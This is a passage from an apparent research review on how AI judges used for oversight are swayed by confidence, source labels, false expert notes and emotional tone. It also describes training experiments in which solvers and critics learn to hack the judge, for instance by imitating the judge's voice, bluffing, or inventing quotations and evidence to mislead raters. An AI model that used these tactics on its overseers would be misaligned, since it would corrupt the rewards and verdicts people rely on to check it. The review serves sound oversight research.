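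Agarwal and Khanna interpret these errors as style overriding truth, but they never had a model defend a falsehood neutrally or the truth forcefully, so we can't tell how many errors the style caused. The judge may already have shared the misconception. Persuasive advocates could also invent supporting facts, such as a special immune system that protects sharks from cancer, and those facts may have misled the judge regardless of style.

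Most of the judges made the fewest confident errors when both sides were limited to 90 to 120 words. Both sides had the same limit, so this isn't evidence of verbosity bias. Very short answers may leave out what the judge needs, and long ones give the false side more room to argue.

### Expert labels

In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) added source labels to answers without changing their text. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash each compared 100 pairs of answers to everyday questions and 100 pairs of short stories. The prompt attributed each text to a human, an expert, a language model or an unknown source, and the researchers then swapped the labels.

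GPT-4o chose the first answer 62% of the time when it was labelled as an expert's and the other as from an unknown source, and 44% of the time when the labels were swapped. The label's pull, as defined earlier, is half of that 18-point difference, or 9 points, about the same as that of the devices in Liu and colleagues' detective debates. "Human" against "unknown" had a pull of 3.5 points for GPT-4o on these questions and 7 on the stories. Labelling one answer as written in 2025 and the other in 1950 had a pull of 15 points, more than the expert label.

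Each comparison used only 100 pairs, so the smaller differences could be chance, and the researchers tested the expert label only on GPT-4o. The pairs also had no correct answer, so the experiment shows that verdicts changed but not that they got worse. If the labels had been true, it would have been sensible to give an expert some weight.

The judges had to give a reason for each verdict, and none of the roughly 3,400 reasons (estimated from the number of conditions reported) mentioned a label. The judges cited clarity, fluency or completeness instead. Most of the verdicts would presumably have been the same without a label, so leaving it out was often accurate. But the expert label must have changed GPT-4o's verdict on at least 18 of 100 pairs, and the reasons it gave for those verdicts didn't mention the label either.

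The format may have encouraged this, because the prompt listed the choice before the reason, and a judge that follows that order has already chosen when it starts to explain. Newer judges sometimes mention a cue. In an example that Lukassen and colleagues reproduce, Claude Sonnet 5.5 noted the claim that 90% of people preferred one answer and rejected it as irrelevant. Still, an overseer can't rely on a judge's explanations to reveal a bias, just as Liu and colleagues couldn't rely on people to name the device that had swayed them.

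### A false note from an expert

A judge that can only read might have to trust an expert. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) had judges assess whether an AI agent had completed a task such as moving a database or fixing a program. These judges could check the work by inspecting files, running code and querying the database, and they were told to investigate before deciding.

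Each judge assessed the work three times without a note and three times with one, and the researchers took the majority verdict from each set of three. The note said that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and confidently reached a conclusion, which was always the opposite of the judge's own. In one case, the judge without the note confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved correctly and scored the work 0.99. With the note, it confirmed the same 200 rows but failed the work.

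The experiment used four judges and five sets of tasks. The note overturned some correct verdicts for every judge on every set, up to 40% in the worst case. Two of the judges were Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, so these results are much more current than those for GPT-4o.

Using Sonnet, Brown and colleagues also varied the note. This time they measured how many extra kinds of error the judge reported in a piece of failed work:

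- An outright claim that the error was present had far more effect than a request to check for it.
- "Definitely" had more effect than "likely", and "might" had the least.
- A domain expert had more effect than an earlier AI judge.
- A note that named a source but made no claim did about as much as irrelevant text of the same length.

So authority seems to add weight to a claim but has little effect on its own. Expressed confidence matters too, though even a note whose writer admitted to only skimming the work led judges to reverse about one correct verdict in ten.

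In most of their overturned verdicts, the two Claude models had investigated properly, reached the right conclusion in their own words, and then deferred to the note. Three models, one of them Opus itself, compared each overturned verdict with the judge's original run and found this pattern in 67% of Sonnet's cases and 75% of Opus's. The smaller judges more often stopped early or made up evidence.

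The notes sometimes helped. Sonnet changed a correct first verdict after a false note 18% of the time, and a wrong first verdict after a true note 30% of the time. It therefore had some ability to tell true notes from false ones, though only about a third of the helpful changes across the judges came from better investigation. A one-line instruction not to defer to earlier reviews cut the harmful changes to 5% but also cut the helpful ones to 12%, mostly by making Sonnet less likely to accept any note.

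An advocate in a debate would have a harder time using notes like these. The notes worked best in the system prompt, where a developer's instructions normally go, or in a message at the end. They had roughly half the effect in the middle of the record of the agent's work, which is closer to where a debater's claims would appear. A debater would also face an opponent who could contradict the claims, while nobody was there to contradict the notes.

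### Citations, padding and emotional tone

In the 2024 experiment by Chen and colleagues, fake references swayed both model judges and people. More recent judges react to them differently. The table below shows how strongly three cues pulled judges toward the answer that contained them, in points, calculated from the accuracy figures that Lukassen and colleagues report when the cue is on the better answer and when it is on the worse one. A negative number means the cue made the judge less likely to choose that answer.

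| Cue added to one answer | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Five judges from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An invented citation | +9 | −13.5 | −26 to −33.5 |
| Padding | +11.5 | −1 | −5.5 to −11.5 |
| An emotional tone | −5.5 | −30.5 | −28 to −40 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded citations and padding, but the judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, penalised both. The typical 2026 judge picked the better answer 67% of the time when neither answer had a citation, but only 31% of the time when the better answer had one.

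It's hard to call it a mistake when a judge marks down answers with fake citations, since some of the citations were implausible and a judge that noticed had good reason for suspicion. A test with real citations would show whether the judges dislike references in general. The form of the authority also seems to matter, because GPT-4o favoured answers labelled as an expert's but avoided ones with an invented citation. Invented citations do mislead some new judges. Yin and colleagues found that they swayed a frontier judge more than assertive wording did.

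Emotional tone had the largest effect. GPT-4-Turbo rewrote answers to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful. When the better answer was emotional, the typical 2026 judge's accuracy fell from 97% to 30%. When the worse answer was emotional, accuracy barely changed, because the judges were already rejecting it. Both answers in each pair were correct but differed in clarity, and a fearful explanation of a sum is probably less clear. The size of the effect is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if one answer were false. Still, the result suggests that the emotional falsehoods in Agarwal and Khanna's experiment would work poorly against a recent judge.

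*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* compares the effect of padding across a broader range of models. Yang, Hou and Yang added the same innocuous text to answers in LLMBar, a set of 419 deliberately tricky comparisons. Susceptibility was 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest judge, and roughly 0.13 for the stronger MiniMax models. Stronger judges were also less affected by answer order, but the best MiniMax model still changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the researchers swapped the answers.

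A stronger judge is therefore less affected by padding, but may not be neutral about it. The 2026 judges tested by Lukassen and colleagues marked down padded answers despite instructions to ignore length. Their median accuracy fell from 97% to 85% when the better answer was padded. Length preferences also differed between model families in tests published in April 2026, so an advocate who has learned to pad answers for one judge may do worse with another.

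### Errors that judges share

Yang and colleagues also tested whether panels reduce these errors. They asked the same model to judge each question several times and measured how closely its errors matched, on a scale from 0 (independent) to 1 (always coinciding). The result was 0.944 to 0.972 for the Qwen3 models and 0.664 to 0.706 for MiniMax.

Correlations of this size remove nearly all the benefit of voting. If a judge is right 70% of the time, a majority vote of five independent copies would be right 84% of the time. With a correlation of 0.7, the majority would be right only 71% of the time, according to the formula that Yang and colleagues use. Their own panels behaved as the formula predicts. Qwen3-1.7B was right 46.3% of the time alone and 48.2% in a panel of five. Mixing different models helped less than it would have if the models had judged independently.

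These correlations cover errors of every kind, not only those due to style. But Lukassen and colleagues found a similar correlation in how judges respond to the cues. When a cue changed one 2026 judge's verdict on a prompt, it changed another's 30% of the time, compared with 10% on prompts where the first judge's verdict stayed the same. This fits the earlier worry about panels of people, that judges with the same weakness will fail on the same debates.

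### Whether step-by-step reasoning protects a judge

Many models can write out their reasoning before they answer. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) compared small Qwen3 models as judges with this feature on and off. For the 4-billion-parameter model, they had another model lengthen the worse answer and counted how often the verdict stayed the same.

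| Change to the prompt | Verdicts unchanged without reasoning | Verdicts unchanged with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Longer worse answer | 73.9% | 83.5% |
| A claim that 90% of people prefer one answer | 86.6% | 91.8% |
| A named source, such as ChatGPT or a human expert | 91.2% | 93.2% |

Reasoning helped with every cue tested and raised accuracy by about 10 points, using less than twice as much computation. Some of the extra consistency may be unrelated to bias, because the figures do not subtract verdicts that would have changed if the same comparison were repeated. A judge that is steadier overall would therefore also score higher. Reasoning did little for the smallest model on hard comparisons, where its accuracy stayed below 50%.

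*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) tested how assertive wording affects model judges and found the largest effect under a chain-of-thought prompt called SCoT. Assertiveness shifted verdicts by 8 to 14 percentage points under SCoT, compared with 4 to 11 under an ordinary prompt and at most 2 under a third method. The judges' explanations also changed more under SCoT, even when their verdicts stayed the same, so the extra reasoning may have gone into justifying the confident answer.

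The Claude judges in Brown and colleagues' study also gave in to the false note more often in runs where they investigated longer. For the two open-weight judges, longer investigation went with fewer errors. Harder cases take longer and are easier to get wrong, so the extra work may not have caused the Claude judges' errors, but it wasn't enough to prevent them. Reasoning helps a judge find the right answer, and Sonnet and Opus had mostly found it before they deferred to the note.

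### Judges that return only a probability

A typed decision model gives a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. Most are language models retrained for this purpose. They appeal to anyone who needs millions of verdicts, because the language-model judges from 2026 cost 37 times as much at the median. Lukassen and colleagues tested eight typed decision models in October 2026.

Each of the eight was biased in three to eight of the twelve tests. Like the other judges, they disliked emotional answers, and most avoided answers with invented citations. They also had weaknesses that recent language-model judges have nearly lost. All eight were sensitive to the order of the answers, and several sided with whichever answer most people supposedly preferred. On that last test, Clef, a retrained version of the language model Qwen3.8-27B, had an excess of 27 verdicts in 100, compared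 with 6 for Qwen itself. The difference could come from the retraining, the format of the request or the lack of an explanation, and the experiment can't separate these causes.

The probability a model judge gives for its verdict partly predicts whether a cue will change that verdict. Excluding two tests, cues changed 30% of the verdicts given with a probability below 0.6, but only 3% of those above 0.9. In the two excluded tests, which used emotional tone and citations on the better answer, cues changed even confident verdicts. Good calibration did not protect judges from the cues either.

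A cue can also move a judge's probability without changing its verdict. With citations, emotional tone, order and claimed majorities, the typical model's probability moved by more than 0.10 on about a fifth of prompts while its choice stayed the same. This is harmless when only the verdict counts, but if a developer uses the probability as a training reward, the model in training is rewarded for the cue.

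Adding one of these models as a second opinion to a language-model judge may not help much, because cues tended to change the verdicts of both kinds of judge on the same prompts (correlation 0.95).

### Good arguments for views the model does not hold

Judges may also rely on overall polish. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, tested whether models argue better for what they believe. They used 145 moral dilemmas and other contested questions, and counted an answer as a model's belief if the model gave it most often and kept it when they reworded the question. Four models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, then argued both sides, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge.

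All four models won more often when defending their own view. But when GPT-5-chat compared individual arguments by the same model on the same question, it rated those that went against that model's own view as clearer and more relevant. Those arguments also contained more evidence and more attacks on the opponent.

The better-written case was therefore often the one the model did not believe, so rewarding arguments for their quality could favor the cases models don't believe. This may be because people tend to elaborate when they lie, and models learned to write from people. A model may also put more work into a case that is harder to make.

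The finding that belief helps a model win is less secure. Haiku chose the same side of a given question in 78% to 86% of its judgements, regardless of who was arguing. If Haiku shared the debaters' moral views, as models trained in similar ways might, the debaters would win more often when defending their own views because the judge already agreed. The questions also had no correct answers, so the experiment can't show whether honest debaters have an advantage on factual questions.

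When the models could choose a side, they often chose one that suited a description of the judge over their own view. In debates where the speakers took turns, Haiku favoured whoever spoke second, while the human judges in the detective debates favoured whoever spoke first.

### Where people and models differ

Judges of both kinds react to style, but not always in the same direction.

| Cue | People | Older or small model judges | Model judges from 2026 |
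|---|---|---|---|
| Hedging | Trust the answer less | Penalise it, often heavily | Penalise it in research papers |
| Added certainty | Trust the answer more, though a plain statement does nearly as well | Penalise it slightly | Mixed in research papers; makes an expert's note more effective |
| Length | Trust longer explanations more | Reward padding, in GPT-3.5 Turbo's case | Penalise padding |
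| Expert or human source | Trust a comment labelled as human more | Prefer answers labelled as an expert's | Defer to an expert's verdict, but avoid invented citations |
| Order | Favoured the first speaker in the detective debates | Often strongly affected | Hardly affected, except for typed decision models |

Hedging has the most consistent effect of these cues, and it is the one an honest advocate is most likely to use. The newest model judges seem to respond to length differently from people, but the comparison isn't exact, because the long explanations that people trusted contained reasons, even if poor ones, while padding contains none.

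The results in the third column come from models that developers have replaced or that are much weaker than a serious overseer would choose. They include all the results from Lee and colleagues, Agarwal and Khanna, Marioriyad and colleagues, and Jayarao and colleagues. These studies are evidence that such biases can exist, but the sizes they report should not be assumed to apply to current judges. Newer models can still have these biases. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an able judge for its time, was highly susceptible to several of twelve biases.

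The differences also affect how to interpret experiments on people. Liu and colleagues used model judges to screen their rewritten debates. If those models disliked some kinds of jargon or padding that people find impressive, the screening would have removed those kinds before any person saw them.

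## Training experiments: what models learn when a judge's approval is the reward

A judge who slightly favours confident answers makes only a few extra mistakes when advocates happen to vary in how confident they sound. But if a developer uses that judge's verdicts as a training reward, the model may learn to sound confident every time. In the experiments so far, researchers chose the advocates' style or left it alone, whereas in a training experiment the style changes in response to the judge.

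### How training enlarges a small bias

Suppose a model plays the consultant in the ship example and a second model judges it. The judge accepts 50% of the plain arguments for the mutiny and 60% of those containing the words "no doubt whatever". Before training, the consultant uses these words in 5% of its arguments, so the judge accepts 50.5% overall and the bias adds half a percentage point. The training algorithm then has the consultant write several arguments for each question, and raises the probability of those that earned above-average reward. If the words spread to every argument, the judge accepts 60%, and the same bias adds ten percentage points.

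Developers often penalise a model for moving away from its original behaviour. Under the usual form of this penalty, the most rewarding strategy multiplies the original odds of using a phrase by:

e^(d/β)

Here d is the extra reward the phrase earns (0.1 in the example) and β is the strength of the penalty. The consultant ends up using the phrase in 28% of its arguments when β is 0.05, and in 89% when β is 0.02.

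A model can earn more approval by giving better answers or by learning tricks that work on the judge. Which it learns depends partly on which is easier, and a trick that works on a judge tends to work on every question. Kenton and colleagues saw signs of this when they trained models on only a fifth of their mathematics problems. When the reward came from the answer key, the model did much better on the problems it had practised than on new ones, but the gap was much smaller when the reward was a judge's approval. They suggest that a judge makes similar errors on all questions, while mathematical skills are more specific to the question.

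### Styles that researchers choose and styles that training finds

Liu and colleagues had a model add jargon to detective speeches, and Agarwal and Khanna told models to defend falsehoods forcefully. These experiments measure how judges react to a style, but not whether a model would adopt it without being told to. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) call misleading behaviour "intended" if researchers induce it through prompts, training data or specially designed rewards, and "unintended" if it comes from ordinary training.

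A style that researchers write into a prompt may not last through training. In one test, Kenton and colleagues told the solver to hide an error in its working and give a wrong answer. Its accuracy started much lower than usual, but because correct answers earned more reward, the solver eventually stopped following the instruction and its accuracy recovered to about the same peak.

Telling the critic to be honest did not have a lasting effect either. Its usual prompt told it to act as an "Honest Broker" and to confirm correct solutions. It often confirmed them early in training but rarely by the end, because its reward depended on the judge rejecting the solution.

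The prompts contributed even to the unintended behaviour in these experiments. The solver was told that it had to convince a judge and that an opponent would look for mistakes. Its instructions called for clear and robust reasoning, and it came to use authoritative language without being told to.

### A solver trained with and without a critic

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind published these experiments in August 2026. They trained a model in roughly the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash on problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult high-school competition. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a weaker model that did not change during training, so it could not learn from its mistakes.

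Besides the debate version, the researchers trained a solver without a critic, so the judge saw only the problem and the solution. They also trained a solver on the answer key, to estimate how well it could do with a perfect reward.

To follow the judge's discrimination during training, they used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

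TP and FN are the numbers of correct solutions that the judge accepts and rejects, and FP and TN are the same for wrong solutions. A perfect judge has an MCC of 1, and a judge no better than chance has an MCC of 0. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 63 of these and 9 of the wrong ones. The MCC is 0.61. If the judge later accepts 69 correct solutions and 27 wrong ones, the MCC falls to 0.20 and the solver's reward rises from 72% to 96%, although the solver still solves only 70 problems.

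Similarly, without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while the judge's MCC fell and the solver's accuracy peaked and then declined. With a critic, the MCC held steady for much longer and the accuracy stayed near its peak.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on unseen problems | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% | Accuracy fell |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% | Accuracy held |
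| Answer key | 77.3% | Accuracy levelled off |

The critic recovered about 45% of the gap between the judge's reward and a perfect one. The gain of two percentage points is modest, but Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that accuracy did not collapse, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

Some of this stability may have come from slower training. To keep the two-player version stable, the researchers cut its learning rate to a quarter, so the model changed less at each step. Only half of its training examples taught the solver to solve problems. Both changes would delay judge hacking as well as learning. But slower training alone would not obviously produce a higher peak, so the critic probably helped.

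Without a critic, the solver learned several ways to win over the judge:

- It used authoritative language and expressed great certainty.
- It took mathematical shortcuts without justifying them.
- It declared some problems flawed.
- It added comments to its solutions in the voice of the judge or of an opponent, usually approving ones.

The last of these appeared in about 90% of solutions when training was 30% complete, and in nearly all of them by 60%. The judge became less thorough, and its written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. All of this happened even though the judge had been instructed to ignore persuasive language.

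So a model can start using authoritative language simply because a judge rewards it. But the fall in accuracy can't be blamed on tone alone. The researchers did not measure how much each tactic contributed, and by the end the imitated voices were probably more common than any style cue. Those voices may have worked by confusing the judge about who was speaking.

Two other attempts to prevent judge hacking did worse than the version with no critic. In one, the judge chose between two solutions, as in ordinary RLHF. The solver learned to exploit this even faster, because the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness. In the other, the solver had to set out its work in short numbered steps. The researchers hoped this would make checking easier, but accuracy peaked lower and then fell rapidly.

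### What the critics learned

With a critic present, the solver showed much less of this behaviour, though it still took shortcuts. The critic learned to point out steps the solver had skipped, which often convinced the judge. It also complained about supposed ambiguities in the problem, such as whether a number had to be real. These complaints sometimes won it a few of the judge's eight votes but rarely a majority.

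These results depended on a word limit. In preliminary runs without one, the critic wrote much longer replies and won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues attribute this to the judge's verbosity bias, which other researchers have measured without training. They report in a blog post about the research that the solver's accuracy also collapsed. This is probably because a solver that loses almost every time earns about the same reward for correct solutions as for wrong ones, so training does little to favor correct ones.

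In the main experiments, the critic lost reward for exceeding a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. Accuracy was similar under all three limits. At 150 words the critic became more aggressive, using bold type and emphatic language, and occasionally dominated the debate.

The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its written evaluation to fewer than 50 words. The critic now relied mostly on bluffing. It made up quotations, accused the solver of misreading the problem, and emphasised its claims with bold type and capital letters. Its valid objections were usually that the solver had copied something wrongly. The judge was easily persuaded by both the bluffs and the valid objections.

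With the weakened judge, both the judge's MCC and the solver's accuracy held up best when the solver could reply to the critic, less well with only a critic, and worst with neither. The rebuttal brought accuracy almost up to the level of the standard judge with one critique. The solver also began using capitals and accusing the critic, so the debate was no more civil. But the judge paid more attention to the mathematics, perhaps because the rebuttal gave it a reason to doubt the critic's claims. With the standard judge, a rebuttal made no difference.

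### Why unrestricted debate training tends to exploit the judge

Kenton and colleagues write that "hacking the judge is probably the default result from training with debate" unless developers restrict the debaters. They base this on current models and forms of debate, and on preliminary runs for which they give no detailed figures. But several features of debate make the claim plausible.

The critic earns reward only when the judge rejects the solution. If the solution is correct, it can do so only by misleading the judge. The critic also sees the solution before replying and can choose whichever objection suits it best, while the solver has to prepare for all of them. Longer replies give the critic more room to mislead the judge.

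Judges may also be hard to convince of the truth. In a side experiment, the researchers used the answer key to train critics to evaluate a fixed solver's solutions. Critics learned reasonably well to say whether a solution was correct when rewarded for that, but improved only slowly when rewarded for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict. The researchers suggest that the judge's votes may have been too noisy to learn from, or that the judge may have been too resistant to changing its verdict. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports that, in tests without training, debate improved verdicts only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The side experiment suggests that this ability may not be enough if the judge responds more readily to other things.

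Kenton and colleagues hypothesise that a model trained strongly against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will find flaws in that source unless something prevents it. Debate is meant to prevent this, but the critic trains against the same fixed judge.

They accept dishonest critics as long as the solver still gains by being right. Developers would keep only the solver's first answer and discard the rest of the debate, so the critic can argue its case regardless of the truth, like a defence lawyer. They see the word limit as a compromise, because it prevents the critic from overwhelming the judge with text but can also prevent it from explaining a subtle error.

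### Better solutions from a misled judge

In a similar experiment in 2026, another team trained a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 to solve and criticise competition problems, with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. The solver's accuracy rose even while the critic hacked the judge, and ended higher than in training without a critic.

Meanwhile, the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language, whether or not it had found a mistake. When the critic had two turns, it would call the solution correct in the first and then attack it in the second, when the solver could no longer reply. With a judge as capable as the debaters, the same thing happened more slowly and to a lesser extent.

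The solver presumably kept improving because the judge still rejected correct solutions less often than wrong ones. In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs, by contrast, the critic almost always won and accuracy collapsed. The plotted results came from one training run per version, so the exact differences between versions may be partly due to chance.

Kenton and colleagues point out that the Qwen model could already solve most of these problems, and think this is why the other team limited its reasoning to 768 tokens (words or pieces of words). Their own solver had more to learn. The Qwen critic could also write several times what a 150-word limit would allow, which may have made judge hacking easier.

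The critic may not need training. Other researchers simulated training by selecting the best of several drafts, and found that a critic helped but that optimising it added little. If that holds, developers could leave the critic untrained, and it would have no chance to learn the judge's weaknesses. But in Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs, using a fixed critic worked no better than using none.

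### Fluent wrong solutions

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models of 0.5 or 1.5 billion parameters on grade-school word problems, without a critic, against a range of frozen judges. Each judge read a solution and answered yes or no without any reasoning, and the reward was its preference for "yes" over "no". Wang applied no penalty for moving away from the original model.

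The table shows how the smaller solver changed over 150 training steps. The accuracy figures come from unseen problems, and the figures for wrong solutions come from training.

| Judge | Solver's accuracy before | Solver's accuracy after | Wrong solutions accepted before | Wrong solutions accepted late in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 33% | 9% | 45% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 33% | 25% | 27% | 86% |
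| Qwen2.5-7B | 33% | 33% | 16% | 47% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 33% | 11% | 45% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33% | 30% | 28% | 76% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 33% | 2% | 43% | 99% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 33% | 21% | 27% | 89% |

The larger solver showed the same pattern, though its accuracy fell less. Across all 12 solver-judge pairs, no solver's average accuracy rose by more than 4 percentage points at any stage.

Small models might not have improved much with any reward, so Wang repeated the training, this time rewarding correct answers according to the answer key. The larger solver gained about 5 points, but the smaller one made no detectable gain, so its failure to improve can't be attributed to the judges. Its accuracy did stay at 32% with the answer key, however, which means the large declines under the judges can be attributed to them.

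Wang describes the wrong solutions that fooled the judges as fluent and confident. For example, the strongest judge accepted a solution in which the solver correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41. Wang examined 220 solutions that had been accepted but were marked as wrong. Of these, 127 used the wrong method, 54 contained an arithmetic slip and 28 misread a number or relation in the problem.

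The solvers did not learn to write longer solutions. Against the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, wrong solutions that fooled it averaged 124 tokens, while those that didn't averaged 146. A judge giving a quick yes or no may have fewer chances to notice a mistake in a short solution. Training exploits only the judge's biases that increase reward in that setting.

These results don't establish that fluency persuaded the judges. Wang did not compare fluent and clumsy versions of the same error, and the judges accepted many wrong solutions before training. One small judge also accepted 97% of the wrong solutions that ran out of space before finishing, which suggests it was hardly checking them.

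Better judges were harder to fool. Wang calculated how many of the wrong solutions that a judge would originally have rejected it accepted later:

fooled fraction = (late acceptance rate − original acceptance rate) ÷ (1 − original acceptance rate)

Both rates refer to wrong solutions. The fraction was 0.37 for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge and 0.98 for the 1.5-billion-parameter one. Judges that discriminated better before training generally had lower fractions, and larger judges had lower fractions than smaller ones from the same family. But size did not reliably predict the fraction across families, since it was 0.85 for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo judge.

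*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) reports a similar result for Qwen3 models trained through self-play on the same set of problems. The share of answers the judge approved rose from about 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed near 20%. The gap would probably be smaller in practice, because the experiment suppressed the model's reasoning to keep its accuracy low.

That research found that such errors fool other judges too, which would make them harder to catch with a second judge. Wang's evidence is mixed. A Llama judge was partly fooled by wrong solutions that had fooled the two larger Qwen judges, but hardly at all by those that had fooled the smallest Qwen judge.

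All of these judges are far weaker than the ones a leading developer would use in late 2026, and Wang's judge did not reason before answering. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how judge hacking develops than of how severe it would be with a current judge.

### Training for human approval

In RLHF, a model trains against a reward model or some other stand-in for people, so it may learn tricks that work on the stand-in but not on people.

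Wen and colleagues tested whether the tricks also work on human judges. They used reward models built from human judgements to train a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long passages, and they trained another model to write programs. Then 35 people judged the answers, with three minutes for each, and 10 students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each.

| Task and reward | Wrong outputs that people accepted before training | After training |
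|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models hardly became more accurate. When answering questions, they learned to make up more convincing evidence, quote selectively and argue more consistently for wrong answers. Their incorrect programs became harder to read, so the students had to rely on tests, which the programs often passed. Neither result is purely about style, and the programs misled people by being harder to follow rather than more fluent.

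For a time, this was the main experimental evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and especially easy to exploit. They corrected the problems in one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claims.

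They do not dispute that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people, but the figures in the table are not a reliable estimate of how often models do so. The experiments in which people rated hedged or assertive answers show that human judgements contain biases a model could exploit, but do not establish that a model trained on those judgements will exploit them.

### Debaters who learned to quote more

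Training advocates to win does not always mislead the judge. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) used the same kind of short-story questions as Michael and colleagues. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to debate a copy of itself, and trained another as a consultant. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that they had trained on earlier human verdicts, and it could not see the story.

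At each turn, the model in training wrote two alternative speeches for the same side. The researchers estimated how confident the judge would be in that side at the end if the debate continued from each speech. They then trained the model to prefer speech 0 over speech 1 with probability:

σ(γ(r₀ − r₁))

Here r₀ and r₁ are the two estimates, σ is the same function as in the detective debates, and γ was 7 for debate. If one speech would leave the judge at 70% and the other at 60%, the model learns to prefer the first with about 67% probability. No step uses the correct answer, so if a misleading style and good evidence had the same effect on the judge, the model would learn to use either one just as readily.

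Training raised the debater's win rate against other versions of itself from 31% to 67%, and judges became 4 percentage points more accurate. Training also made the consultant more persuasive, but judges who heard the consultant did not become more accurate.

After training, the debater quoted nearly twice as many words from the story as before. The consultant quoted 70% fewer, though this varied so much that the drop was barely statistically significant. In the consultant's second speech, 98% of the quoted text repeated quotations from its first.

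The consultants' tactics also seem to have been more specific to the judge they were trained with. GPT-4o, which had not been part of the training, judged the same models. Win rates with the two judges were almost perfectly correlated for the debaters (0.98), but much less so for the consultants (0.51). Better use of evidence should convince both judges, so the consultants may have learned to exploit weaknesses particular to the original judge.

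Arnesen and colleagues argue that a tactic that works equally well for true and false answers should not make a judge more accurate. Because the judge did become more accurate, the debaters must have learned something informative, even if they also picked up some tricks.

Most of debate's benefit seems to have come from the judge seeing the case for both answers, rather than from the debaters refuting each other. Accuracy was 77% in debate and 75% when the judge read two consultants' speeches side by side, neither written in response to the other. With a single consultant, it was 68%.

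The debaters had better options than the critics did in the mathematics experiments. A critic facing a correct solution could do little except bluff, while a debater could always look for a stronger quotation, which the software would mark as genuine. Both debaters could also use the same tricks of style, which would tend to cancel out. The critic always argued for rejection and had always seen the solution first, so the judge had no such protection against the critic's tricks.

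The amount of training may matter too. Arnesen and colleagues trained a small model for only two rounds, and they caution that stronger debaters might find ways to confuse the judge.

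## Tests of instructing judges to discount style

The simplest defence against style is to tell the judge to ignore it. Kenton and colleagues gave their judge such an instruction, but the solver still learned to fool the judge. An instruction is easy to add, though, and it could help against advocates who have not trained against that judge.

An instruction to discount style may help a judge tell correct arguments from wrong ones, or it may only make the judge accept fewer of both. Suppose a judge accepts 80% of correct arguments and 40% of wrong ones. The table compares an instruction that lowers both rates by 20 percentage points with one that lowers only the second.

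| Effect of the instruction | Correct arguments accepted | Wrong arguments accepted | Accuracy if half the arguments are correct | Accuracy if a fifth are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 40% | 70% | 64% |
| Blanket distrust | 60% | 20% | 70% | 76% |
| Better discrimination | 80% | 20% | 80% | 80% |

A judge who distrusts every argument accepts fewer wrong ones but also rejects more correct ones. This looks like an improvement only when most of the arguments in the test are wrong, so a fair test needs plenty of correct arguments too.

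A judge who must choose between two debaters can't reject both, but can still overcorrect by siding with whoever sounds less sure. A good instruction reduces the effect of confidence on the judge's choice to about zero without making it negative.

### Warning jurors about confident witnesses

American courts have warned jurors about eyewitnesses since the 1970s, so there is more research on these warnings than on instructing the judges of AI debates. According to *An Examination of the Causes and Solutions to Eyewitness Error*, the most widely used warning is the Telfaire instruction. It lists things for jurors to consider, such as whether the witness had a good opportunity to see the offender.

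Greene's *Judge's Instruction on Eyewitness Testimony* (1988) tested the Telfaire instruction on people watching a videotaped trial. Without the instruction, 41% convicted when the identification was strong and 3% when it was weak. With it, the rates were 7% and 3% respectively. The warning made jurors much worse at telling strong identifications from weak ones. A version in simpler language also made jurors more sceptical but no better at telling the two apart, and another team found that the Telfaire instruction had no effect.

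In 2012 New Jersey introduced the much more detailed Henderson instructions. They explain how memory works and how a police line-up can mislead a witness, and warn that a witness's confidence alone may not show that an identification is reliable. In *The Novel New Jersey Eyewitness Instruction Induces Skepticism but Not Sensitivity*, Papailiou, Yokum and Robertson (2015) showed 335 people a murder trial lasting about 35 minutes. In one version, the officer running the line-up did not know who the suspect was and showed the witness eight photographs. In the other, the officer knew, asked leading questions, showed five photographs and told the witness that the choice was right.

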